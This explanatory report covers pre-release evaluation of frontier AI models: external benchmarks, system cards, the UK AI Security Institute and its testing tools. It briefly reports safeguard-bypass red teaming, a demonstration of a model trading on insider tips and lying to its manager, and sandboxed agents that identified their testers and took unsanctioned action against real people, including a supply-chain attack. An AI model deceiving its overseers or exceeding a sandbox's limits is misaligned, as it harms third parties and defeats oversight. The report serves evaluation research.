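# External benchmarks in the pre-release evaluation of frontier AI models

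## How a frontier model is tested before release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Before a company releases such a model, it tests what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its protections against misuse hold. A small number of outside organisations also do some testing. All of this testing is called pre-release evaluation. Much of it uses benchmarks, many of them written wholly or partly by people outside the company. These external benchmarks now inform decisions about models that might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, so it matters what they measure and how much people can rely on them.

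### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which lets people compare models. One example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles released in March 2025. Each task shows two to four pairs of grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The model then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. If the rule were "flip left to right" (the real ones are much harder), the row 1 0 0 would become 0 0 1, the row 2 5 0 would become 0 5 2, and a model given 3 0 7 should answer 7 0 3.

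Each answer is checked against the correct grid, and a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. *Think Fast* (2026), a study that ran models on these puzzles, used a scoring program that accepted only exact matches, so one wrong cell meant failure. Random guessing scored about 0%.

A model's score means little without a comparison, so many benchmarks include a human baseline. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers collected 13,405 attempts from 407 volunteers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, reports that people needed about 300 seconds for an average task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers dropped from their evaluation sets any task that fewer than two people had solved. The baseline therefore shows that people without special training can solve each task, but not that an ordinary person would solve all of them.

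In May 2025 the best models scored 3% on a set of puzzles whose designers regarded anything under 5% as probably noise. Less than sixteen months later, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, safeguards and risk judgements. The three other models in the card's comparison scored between 89.2% and 92.5%, so the puzzles now barely separate the leading models.

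### From training to outside testing

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different protections. Anthropic first trained it on web text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to act as an assistant. Its knowledge cutoff is June 2026, which left at most three months for the rest of the training, the tests on the finished version and the write-up.

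Anthropic saves copies of the model during training, called snapshots, and tests several of them before training ends. It bases its final judgement of risk on the version it means to release and on the trend across the earlier snapshots. Starting early leaves more time for testing, which is useful when a test needs a panel of biologists. But a snapshot can differ from the released model, so its results apply to that model only as far as the two behave alike.

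There is a second reason to test something other than the product. Ordinary versions of the model refuse dangerous requests, and refusals spoil a measurement of danger: a model that declines to discuss a virus will score badly whether or not it knows the answer. So developers also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to see roughly what an attacker would have if the safeguards failed. Anthropic's experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot when they tried to draw help with biological and chemical weapons out of Mythos 5.1. (The usual name for this kind of adversarial probing is red teaming.)

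The helpful-only snapshot still refused some requests, and Anthropic suspects that some of the scientific weaknesses the experts saw were worse in it than in the finished model. If that is right, the sessions somewhat understated what the finished model can do. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the finished model and kept its conclusion, with modestly lower confidence.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. METR, one of the outside testers, received scores on 212 benchmarks. The company also ran uplift trials, which measure how much the model's help improves people's performance on a task, and automated conversations that probe for bad behaviour. Its staff used the model for their own work too, and when Anthropic judged whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers, it gave most weight to what those researchers had seen in daily use. It didn't rerun its older automated tests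 of AI research skill, because recent models had already exceeded the best human results on many of them.

Outsiders took part in the testing in several ways. Some had written a test that Anthropic then ran. Others ran their own benchmark and reported the score, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with the grid puzzles. A third group worked on the model directly. METR had access for ten business days, and a company called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says its external evaluators' findings contribute to both its risk judgements and its decision to launch. The developer still has most of the control in these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues note that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

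### Who the outside testers are

The best-known government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It took its current name in February 2025, when its brief was narrowed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers directed the institute towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million of public money, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

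The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't block a release, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". In an early statement of its approach, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), said that it was a secondary check and not a regulator, that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions, and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe.

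It can find problems and tell the developers about them, and the developers try to fix them and report back. In spring 2026, its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most documents of the period use. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

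The centre's main work has stayed much the same throughout. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models, and says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. With the deals announced that month, all five of the largest US developers had agreed to early testing. These deals are also voluntary, and the centre had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre is also small, with a 2026 budget of about $10 million.

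The private testers tend to specialise:

- **METR**, formerly ARC Evals, studies what AI agents can do on their own, an agent being a system that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser. With Mythos 5.1 it looked at whether the model could automate AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and added a few tests of its own, and it made clear that it was not checking whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.
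- **Apollo Research** studies deception. For the Bletchley summit it put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and fed it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. This was a demonstration in a toy setting, and the institute warned against reading it as an estimate of how often models would do such things in real use.
- **Irregular** works on cybersecurity. Together with the AI Security Institute it found that evaluators need to let recent models read and write very large amounts of text before their full hacking ability shows.
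- **SecureBio** works on biological risk and writes tests that developers run themselves. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images that it made with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.
- **Gray Swan** attacks safeguards. It has an automated attacker, Shade, which it trained partly on techniques from its own Arena, and it turned Shade loose on Fable 5.1.

### Thresholds and the risk judgement

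Developers set out how they will respond to test results in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The framework describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would become seriously dangerous without stronger protection. If the tests indicate that the model has reached this threshold, or can't rule that out, the developer has to put the stronger safeguards in place. These can include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block some of them), limits on who gets access, and tighter security against theft of the model.

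Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team needs to develop a new weapon. Neither definition includes a numerical cutoff, so someone has to decide whether a benchmark score and the testers' other observations show that a model can "significantly help".

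Mythos 5.1 beat the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test and scored above Anthropic's cutoffs on two longer virology tasks. Anthropic concluded only that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold and said the question was hard to settle with full confidence, but it applied the matching safeguards anyway. The automated scores for CB-2 were also high, but the experts found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that took expertise to catch, and Anthropic decided that the model fell short of that threshold. Anthropic still applied the extra limits on biology research that it had put on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

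This is a cautious way to use uncertain evidence. Once the safeguards are in place, though, it matters less whether the model has crossed the line, and Anthropic says it may then spend less time on the question.

As a result of these judgements, Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, went to vetted people and organisations. A developer can also decide against general release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

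The system card comes out with the model. Anthropic also periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, and the system card for a new model describes what has changed since the latest risk report. For Fable and Mythos 5.1, that was the August 2026 report.

### Three uses of a score

Scores in a system card do different jobs, and a reader who mixes them up will draw the wrong conclusion. Some show customers what they would be buying: how well the model repairs software, reads legal files or solves the grid puzzles. Others help the developer judge danger, for instance by counting how many known software flaws the model can turn into working attacks. A third kind checks the safeguards. Gray Swan's attacker put 200 harmful or dual-use questions to Fable 5.1 and got useful information on two. (Dual-use here means that both attackers and defenders could use the answer.)

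A refusal counts differently in each kind of test. On OSWorld 2.0, a customer-facing test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, so its published result probably understates its skill. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a refusal hides the capability being measured, so Anthropic turned the safeguards off for its cyber tests and used a helpful-only snapshot for much of its biology testing. In a safeguard test, refusing a harmful request counts as a correct response.

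A developer can also report the same skill as both a benefit and a risk. Anthropic lists protein design and biological data analysis among the model's selling points, as aids to basic research and drug development. In its weapons assessment, it treats skill at designing biological sequences as an early warning sign, because someone would also need that skill to enhance a pathogen.

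## What makes a benchmark external

The first cybersecurity benchmark in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is ExploitBench, which was written by two people outside Anthropic. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) presents 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and software that measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. Lee and Brumley work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley is also at the security company Bugcrowd. In May 2026 they published scores for nine models. Anthropic gave them credits and access to Claude Mythos Preview but had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. In September Anthropic itself ran the benchmark on Mythos 5.1, using Lee and Brumley's software, and published the score in the card.

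The tasks were the same both times, but the May results were more independent. Outside authorship, even in part, is enough to make a benchmark external, but it leaves a good deal open. There are four questions to ask about a score:

- Who wrote the tasks and the rule for scoring them?
- Who holds the answers? Whoever has them could leak them or train a model on them.
- Who ran the test? The tester also chooses the version of the model, the prompts, the time limit and often the grader.
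- Who decides what to publish, and when?

The table applies these questions to seven tests that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. In one of them, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), models try to turn almost 900 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel into working attacks. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, helped develop two tasks on biological sequences. For GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as its benchmark for real-world work, models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets. The last column shows who published the score, because the right to publish often depends on a private agreement. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

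| Test | Who wrote it | Who holds the answers | Who ran it | Who published the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Two outside researchers | No answer key; a program checks each attack | Anthropic, on the authors' software | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym | Academics, with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | No answer key; the model must fetch a secret code, and an AI judge checks how | Anthropic | Anthropic |
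| OSS-Fuzz test | Anthropic, using Google's public project | No answer key; Anthropic grades the type of attack | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic and Mozilla | No answer key; the model must copy a secret | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Dyno tasks | Dyno and Anthropic | Dyno | Anthropic ran the models, Dyno graded them | Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize Foundation | ARC Prize Foundation | ARC Prize Foundation | The foundation, then Anthropic |
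| GDPval-AA v2 | OpenAI (tasks), Artificial Analysis (scoring) | No answer key; blind comparison of two models' work | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, then Anthropic |

Anthropic ran all the tests of dangerous skills in the table, and outsiders ran only the grid puzzles and the office work. The developer therefore had the most control over the scores that matter most for safety.

### Writing the tasks

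A developer that writes its own test can choose problems that suit it, even without meaning to. On a test for customers, it benefits from problems its model can solve, but on a test of danger it may benefit from problems its model fails, because a low score makes release easier. Outside authors have less reason to favor either kind of problem, and they may define success differently. Lee and Brumley, for example, objected to benchmarks that count a crash as a successful attack, so they divided an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program.

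The drawback is that an external benchmark matches the danger being evaluated less closely. ExploitBench covers one piece of software and gives the model the official fix for each flaw, which shows where the flaw is. Lee and Brumley warn against reading its scores as a rate of real attacks, since they didn't grade skills such as evading detection or handling an unknown version of the target.

Outside authors cannot write tests for some dangers. CoBench, for example, is one of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could replace the company's researchers. The model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, which nobody else has, and must find the cause of a fault that the company's engineers solved.

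Other benchmarks have mixed origins. Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds open-source programs unusual inputs to make them crash. Anthropic took about 830 of the project's entry points, asked the model to find and exploit a flaw through each one, and graded the results on a five-level scale. The entry points came from Google's project, but Anthropic set the task, so this is an in-house test. Firefox 147 is harder to classify because Anthropic made it with Mozilla, which develops the browser. The test starts from crashes that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, so it leaves out any flaw that Opus 4.6 missed.

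ExploitGym raises a different problem, because seven of its 16 authors work at companies whose models it ranks. According to Wang and colleagues, the academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some experiments. Involving three rivals gives some protection against tasks that favour one of them, since the others would object, but not against assumptions that all three share.

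The companies' help also affected the comparison. Claude Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and only two Anthropic models got a six-hour run per task in addition to the standard two-hour run. But the academics could hardly have managed without that help. When OpenAI's normal safety filters were on, they blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5.

A developer can also edit an outside benchmark. CritPt is a set of 71 theoretical physics problems written by working physicists. Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements that reviewers had flagged as ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped, and reported scores on the new version as CritPT-Corrected. The questions are probably better now, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the original.

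### Keeping the answers

A developer that never has the answers can't accidentally train on them or adjust a model until it passes. (Test material in training data is called contamination.) The Dyno tasks use sequences that Dyno has not published. On the first task, Anthropic ran its models and sent the results to Dyno for grading. On the second, each model could submit its predictions to a Dyno server only once.

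The ARC Prize Foundation's test sets are only semi-private. The foundation doesn't publish the puzzles, but it has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. This became a problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By September, the foundation had verified scores for the model's successor, Fable 5.1.

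Another solution is to create the answer during the test. ExploitBench's grader sets new random values in each of three rounds, and an attack has to work in all three. An attack that relies on a memory address copied from elsewhere fails when the address changes. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such fixed addresses, and none earned credit. Models can still learn the general technique from public write-ups, as a human researcher would, and Lee and Brumley saw them do so.

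Secrecy can lower a benchmark's quality, because people can't correct questions they can't read. Anthropic could repair CritPt only because it had the problem statements. One compromise is to publish most of a benchmark and hold some back, as the legal AI company Harvey did with its Legal Agent Benchmark. On 1,235 of the public tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 met every grading criterion 19.1% of the time. On 120 held-out tasks, Artificial Analysis measured 16.7%. The difference is about three tasks out of 120, and the two testers used different software and settings, so there is little sign that the model had memorised the public set.

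### Running the test

Two honest testers can get different scores from the same questions. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the models stay in the same order. When Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order, though Anthropic didn't regard the changes as meaningful. On a hard set of questions about US Treasury documents, Anthropic reported 67.1% for Mythos 5 when it was given extracted text. Databricks, which wrote the benchmark, got 57.9% from Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, when it had to read the pages as images.

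A developer that runs its own tests can choose the more flattering set-up, and it will tend to notice errors that lower its score before errors that raise it. An outside run is a check on both, and where one exists, its results are fairly close to Anthropic's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5. The public leaderboard had 51.8% and 44.5%, so Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 was the lower of the two.

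For dangerous skills, though, the developer is often better placed to run the tests. It can test versions that are unfinished or have no safeguards, with as much computing power as it likes, and without showing them to anyone else. An outsider with ordinary access tests the product with its safeguards in place.

#### A model that judges itself

ExploitGym grades in two stages. The model first has to fetch a secret code that it can reach only by breaking in, which proves that the attack worked. Then an AI judge reads the record and decides whether the attack used the assigned flaw or an easier one nearby. Wang and colleagues generally used two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and sent disagreements to people, but Claude was the only judge for the experiments that Anthropic ran. On 58 attacks that experts had already labelled, GPT-5.5 was right every time, while Claude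 was right on 56 and wrongly gave credit for the other two.

In its September card, Anthropic went further and had each model judge its own attacks. The ExploitGym paper gives an idea of how much this could matter. Mythos Preview fetched 226 codes, and the judge accepted 157. A judge that accepted every code would have raised the score by 44%, but it couldn't have given credit for an attack that didn't work.

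Self-judging is a bigger problem for comparing models than for assessing danger. Each model faces a different judge, so a higher score could come from better attacks or more lenient judging. For assessing danger, this matters less because a model that breaks in through the wrong flaw has still broken in, and Wang and colleagues treat those cases as an important sign of ability. Publishing both counts, as they did, removes most of the problem.

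#### A score from a rival

Anthropic takes most of its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. This avoids the bias that could arise if Anthropic ran the tests itself, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no incentive to get the best results from an OpenAI model. But a figure that OpenAI measured and published is still an in-house result, even when it appears in Anthropic's system card.

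Test conditions may also differ. On BenchCAD, where models write code to reproduce mechanical parts from pictures, Anthropic tested its own models on a random 1,000 files and compared the results with OpenAI's score on all 17,900. Anthropic says the smaller set has historically given scores within 0.01 of the full one (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the sample probably matters little here, but differences in prompts and software could matter more.

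### Publishing the results

An outsider who controls publication can report a bad result that the developer would prefer to leave out. Lee and Brumley had this freedom with ExploitBench. METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, by contrast, appeared in Anthropic's card, where METR said it had also used a source it could not disclose. Readers therefore can't check that part of its reasoning. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when the evidence includes company plans or working attacks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, set their own measures and work on standard terms, so that a company can't pick an auditor who will go easy on it.

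Commercial testers have more freedom to publish. Artificial Analysis (2026) helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before its release and announced the results on launch day. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) describes the same arrangement for that model in July, and the company did the same for Fable 5.1 in September. Buyers get an outside comparison as soon as the model goes on sale. But a tester needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model early.

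Its headline number, the Intelligence Index, combines several tests. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, 60 in July and 62 in September, presumably because the index changed. Scores from different months therefore can't be compared.

### When a weaker model answers

Fable 5 was harder for these testers to evaluate because its classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and a flagged prompt never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal, and could either send the question to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed it.

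Artificial Analysis kept the substitute answers in its results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they affected roughly 8% of the tasks in the index, mostly science questions. The Decoder contrasts this with Anthropic's statement that the switch affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because hard science makes up a far larger share of a benchmark than of ordinary work. The share of substitute answers was only 2% on GDPval-AA's office tasks.

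Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. Its *Claude Fable 5* notes a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Averaging hid almost all of this effect in the company's overall index, which fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

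Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, separately reports results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8.

The blended score shows what customers get if they accept the substitute, and the stricter score what they get if they don't. Scoring only the unaided tasks comes closest to measuring the model's own skill, but only on subjects that the classifiers allow. None of these methods can show how dangerous the underlying model would be without its safeguards. Measuring that requires Mythos 5, which wasn't publicly released.

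The problem was smaller with Fable 5.1 but didn't go away. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that substitute models produced about 4% of the output on its index. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the score on an older version of Terminal-Bench fell from 85.02% to 79.03% once the company stopped giving credit for tasks a substitute had helped with. Substitutes had helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and the size of the drop implies that 16 of those had been counted as passes.

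How often Fable 5.1 refused depended on the software around the model. LatchBio, which writes biology benchmarks, ran it on SpatialBench-Verified, one of LatchBio's benchmarks, and saw it refuse 49.3% of the time in one program and 16.8% in another. Anthropic's card gives a score of 77.6% on the same benchmark, but that score is for Mythos 5.1. A biologist deciding whether to buy Fable 5.1 would learn more from LatchBio's refusal rates than from that score.

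## Public and private tests at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which many documents call UK AISI, runs some tests that anyone can download and others that it keeps private. A private test can still be external. For example, outside hacking experts helped write the institute's private cyber tasks, although the institute holds the answers. The institute has also published the software it uses to run its tests.

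### How Inspect runs a test

The institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, argued in the UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, that testers could work together only if they shared an approach. According to the software's guide, UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test has three main parts.

The dataset is usually a table with two columns, one for the question and one for the right answer or grading instructions. In one sample question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The answer column contains "pantry".

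The solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. A longer one might ask the model to reason step by step, then to criticise and revise its answer.

The scorer compares the result with the answer column. Matching the text is enough for a one-word reply, but a model may give the answer "pantry" within a paragraph, so in this example the scorer uses another call to a model to grade the result.

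A test of an agent usually also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code without touching the tester's other systems. In a hacking example from the guide, UK AISI gives the model a command line and Python and tells it to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Hacking competitions use the same kind of task, known as "capture the flag". The solver runs a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and sees the result, and it allows three attempts and 30 messages. The scorer then only has to check whether the model's answer contains the flag.

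Sandboxes can fail. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts, describes an April 2026 trial in which an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. Later that year the institute disclosed a worse case, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (one that goes through software or services the victim relies on). In October the institute described the security changes it had made and said some work remained.

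Other testers have adopted Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) reports that Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial and that METR built its testing platform on it. By then, more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect.

### Borrowing tests and buying them

In November 2024 the institute added a collection of ready-made benchmarks, Inspect Evals. Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations were each writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which led to duplicated work, little peer review and fewer tests. The institute built the collection with two outside groups, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It started with dozens of evaluations, including SWE-bench (repairing real software), Cybench (hacking challenges) and GAIA (questions for an assistant that can browse the web).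 Agent benchmarks like these had been slow to set up, but testers could now run each one with a single command. By June 2026 the collection had more than 200 evaluations.

Other people created most of these benchmarks, and the institute and its partners added a common working version of each. One use that matters before a release, listed in Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, is making sense of unusual results during a testing exercise. If a new model does unexpectedly badly on private tasks, a familiar public benchmark can help show whether the problem is in the model or the tester's set-up.

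The collection has since become harder to contribute to. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it and accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to its *Inspect Evals*. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs.

UK AISI tried paying for new tests of dangers that existing benchmarks covered poorly. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for tests of what agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet, and for better agent scaffolds, meaning the prompts, tools and error handling around a model. Applicants first sent in a design. Those whose test designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test with feedback from staff. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. At those rates, £15,000 covers 75 to 150 hours of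 work, so the scheme suited single tasks better than whole benchmarks. The institute received more interest than it had expected and extended the first deadline by two weeks.

### The joint tests of 2024

Two reports from late 2024 describe in unusual detail how the institute combined public and private tests. It wrote them with its American counterpart, then the US AI Safety Institute. The first covers tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The second covers tests of OpenAI's o1, released in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave the developer early findings before the release.

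| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | LAB-Bench (public), five of its eight question sets | Results withheld |
| Hacking | Cybench (public), 40 challenges | 32 private tasks and 15 public ones from the CSAW competition |
| Software and AI research | MLAgentBench (public), 9 of its 13 tasks | About 14 groups of tasks, just over half adapted from METR's public and private sets; also GAIA and other public tests |
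| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | HarmBench (public) | HarmBench and GPQA (public), AgentHarm (partly public), Criminal Activity (private) |

The US institute relied on public benchmarks but changed them. It fixed bugs in Cybench and rewrote MLAgentBench's instructions so that models wasted less time working out what to do. When testing o1, it also turned 200 of LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions on DNA and protein sequences into open-ended ones. The models mostly did worse without options, and o1 often missed by one, for example answering 380 when the answer key had 379. These changes were sensible but, like Anthropic's corrections to CritPt, they make the scores harder to compare with other people's.

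Even the institute's own scores changed between reports. On MLAgentBench, where 0% is the starting program's score and 100% is the best human result, Sonnet averaged 57% in the first report and 49% in the second. Between the two reports, the US institute had raised the message limit from 60 to 100, doubled the number of attempts and changed the rules for submitting work. Chance could also explain much of the drop, since there were so few tasks.

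#### What the institutes found

Sonnet's results were similar to those of models already on the market. On Cybench it solved 13 of the 40 challenges within ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 14. On the UK institute's tasks it did slightly better than its predecessor. It solved 90% of the tasks meant for technical people with no security training, up from 82%, and 36% of those for a "cybersecurity apprentice", up from 29%, a difference of one task out of 14.

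UK staff also helped Sonnet with some tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. One private task had three flaws to exploit. Sonnet regularly found two of them but showed no sign of being able to exploit the crucial one, even with hints. This gives more information about how close the model was to succeeding than a plain fail does.

o1 ranked differently on the two institutes' hacking tests. It came first on Cybench, solving 18 of the 40 challenges against 14 for the next best model. On the UK institute's tasks for non-experts, it solved 79%, behind Sonnet's 90%. Both gaps were within the margin of error, so the results didn't contradict each other, but someone who saw only one of them could have ranked the models in the wrong order. The choice of tasks probably contributed to the difference, since the challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, which makes up 15 of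 Cybench's 40.

The o1 results are also less reliable because the early version that the institutes received often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its output, and staff had to adapt their agents to handle this. On a set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

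OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated 5 December, mentions that the institutes had tested a version of o1 but leaves out their results. The institutes published them on 18 December.

#### Did the public tasks inflate the scores?

The UK institute compared Sonnet's performance on public hacking tasks with its performance on private ones. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, as it might if it had seen some of the public ones in training. But the comparison was weak because there were few tasks, the two groups covered different things, and the people who rated the difficulty knew which tasks were public. The institute took the result as some evidence that its broad conclusions weren't due to contamination. It didn't repeat the comparison in the report on o1.

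That second report mistakenly gives two different scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results, which cover 13 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%; five would be 38%, and six would be 46%. Readers can't work out which figure is right because the tasks are private and the report doesn't list which ones o1 solved. For Cybench, the same report lists every model's success rate on every challenge, and anyone can run the challenges again.

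### More private tasks and more public tools

The institute had begun writing its own hacking tasks by May 2024. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) gives two reasons: public challenges are meant for teaching, so they may miss the skills that matter most in an attack, and models may have seen them in training. Experts wrote ten private challenges for the institute, and it was using 32 by the time of the joint tests.

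By December 2025, private tests supplied most of what the institute published about models' abilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 models and relies mainly on pooled results from the institute's internal evaluations. For biology and chemistry, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In most tests, each model tried every task ten times, and the report's charts show the best result up to each date. The institute withheld the details of high-risk tasks.

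The report also includes results from SWE-bench, which did something the private tests couldn't. The institute ran the strongest models with a basic scaffold and compared them with the best agents that outsiders had built. In late 2024 the outside agents had an average success rate almost 40% higher. Outsiders could build those agents because they had the benchmark to practise on. Nobody outside can do that for the private tasks, so scores on those may understate what a determined user could get from the same model. (By 2025 the gap on SWE-bench had narrowed, though the institute couldn't tell why.)

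In 2026 the AI Security Institute continued to follow this pattern in its cyber work, using its own tasks and simulated networks. Private tasks are useful for tracking progress because they can be reused for years with less risk that models have learned the answers. In July the institute reported on two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared them with its own 2025 results. It found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Other researchers could download both models' parameters, but they couldn't repeat the test.

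The institute still works with its US counterpart. In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models at hacking.

Over the same period the institute published several benchmarks. RepliBench, from spring 2025, measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, tests whether an agent can break out of the kind of container testers run it in. RealityTest, from June 2026, tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. These are external benchmarks for any developer that runs them. The first two test abilities that are among those that worry people most, so the institute doesn't keep every test of a dangerous ability private.

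The institute has been most open with its tools and methods. The Engineering Playbook explains how to run untrusted code safely, track calls to models and find enough computing power. Later releases include Transect, which helps testers follow what an agent did during a long run, and a program that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. In October 2026 the institute also set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and how it would work with them and others to develop those practices.

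### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The best argument for private tests is that they guard against contamination. The protection is incomplete because the tasks usually pass through the developer's servers, as the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, UK AISI therefore asked for guarantees that developers wouldn't log its tests. It also wanted to share enough for developers to trust and act on the results without revealing its full method.

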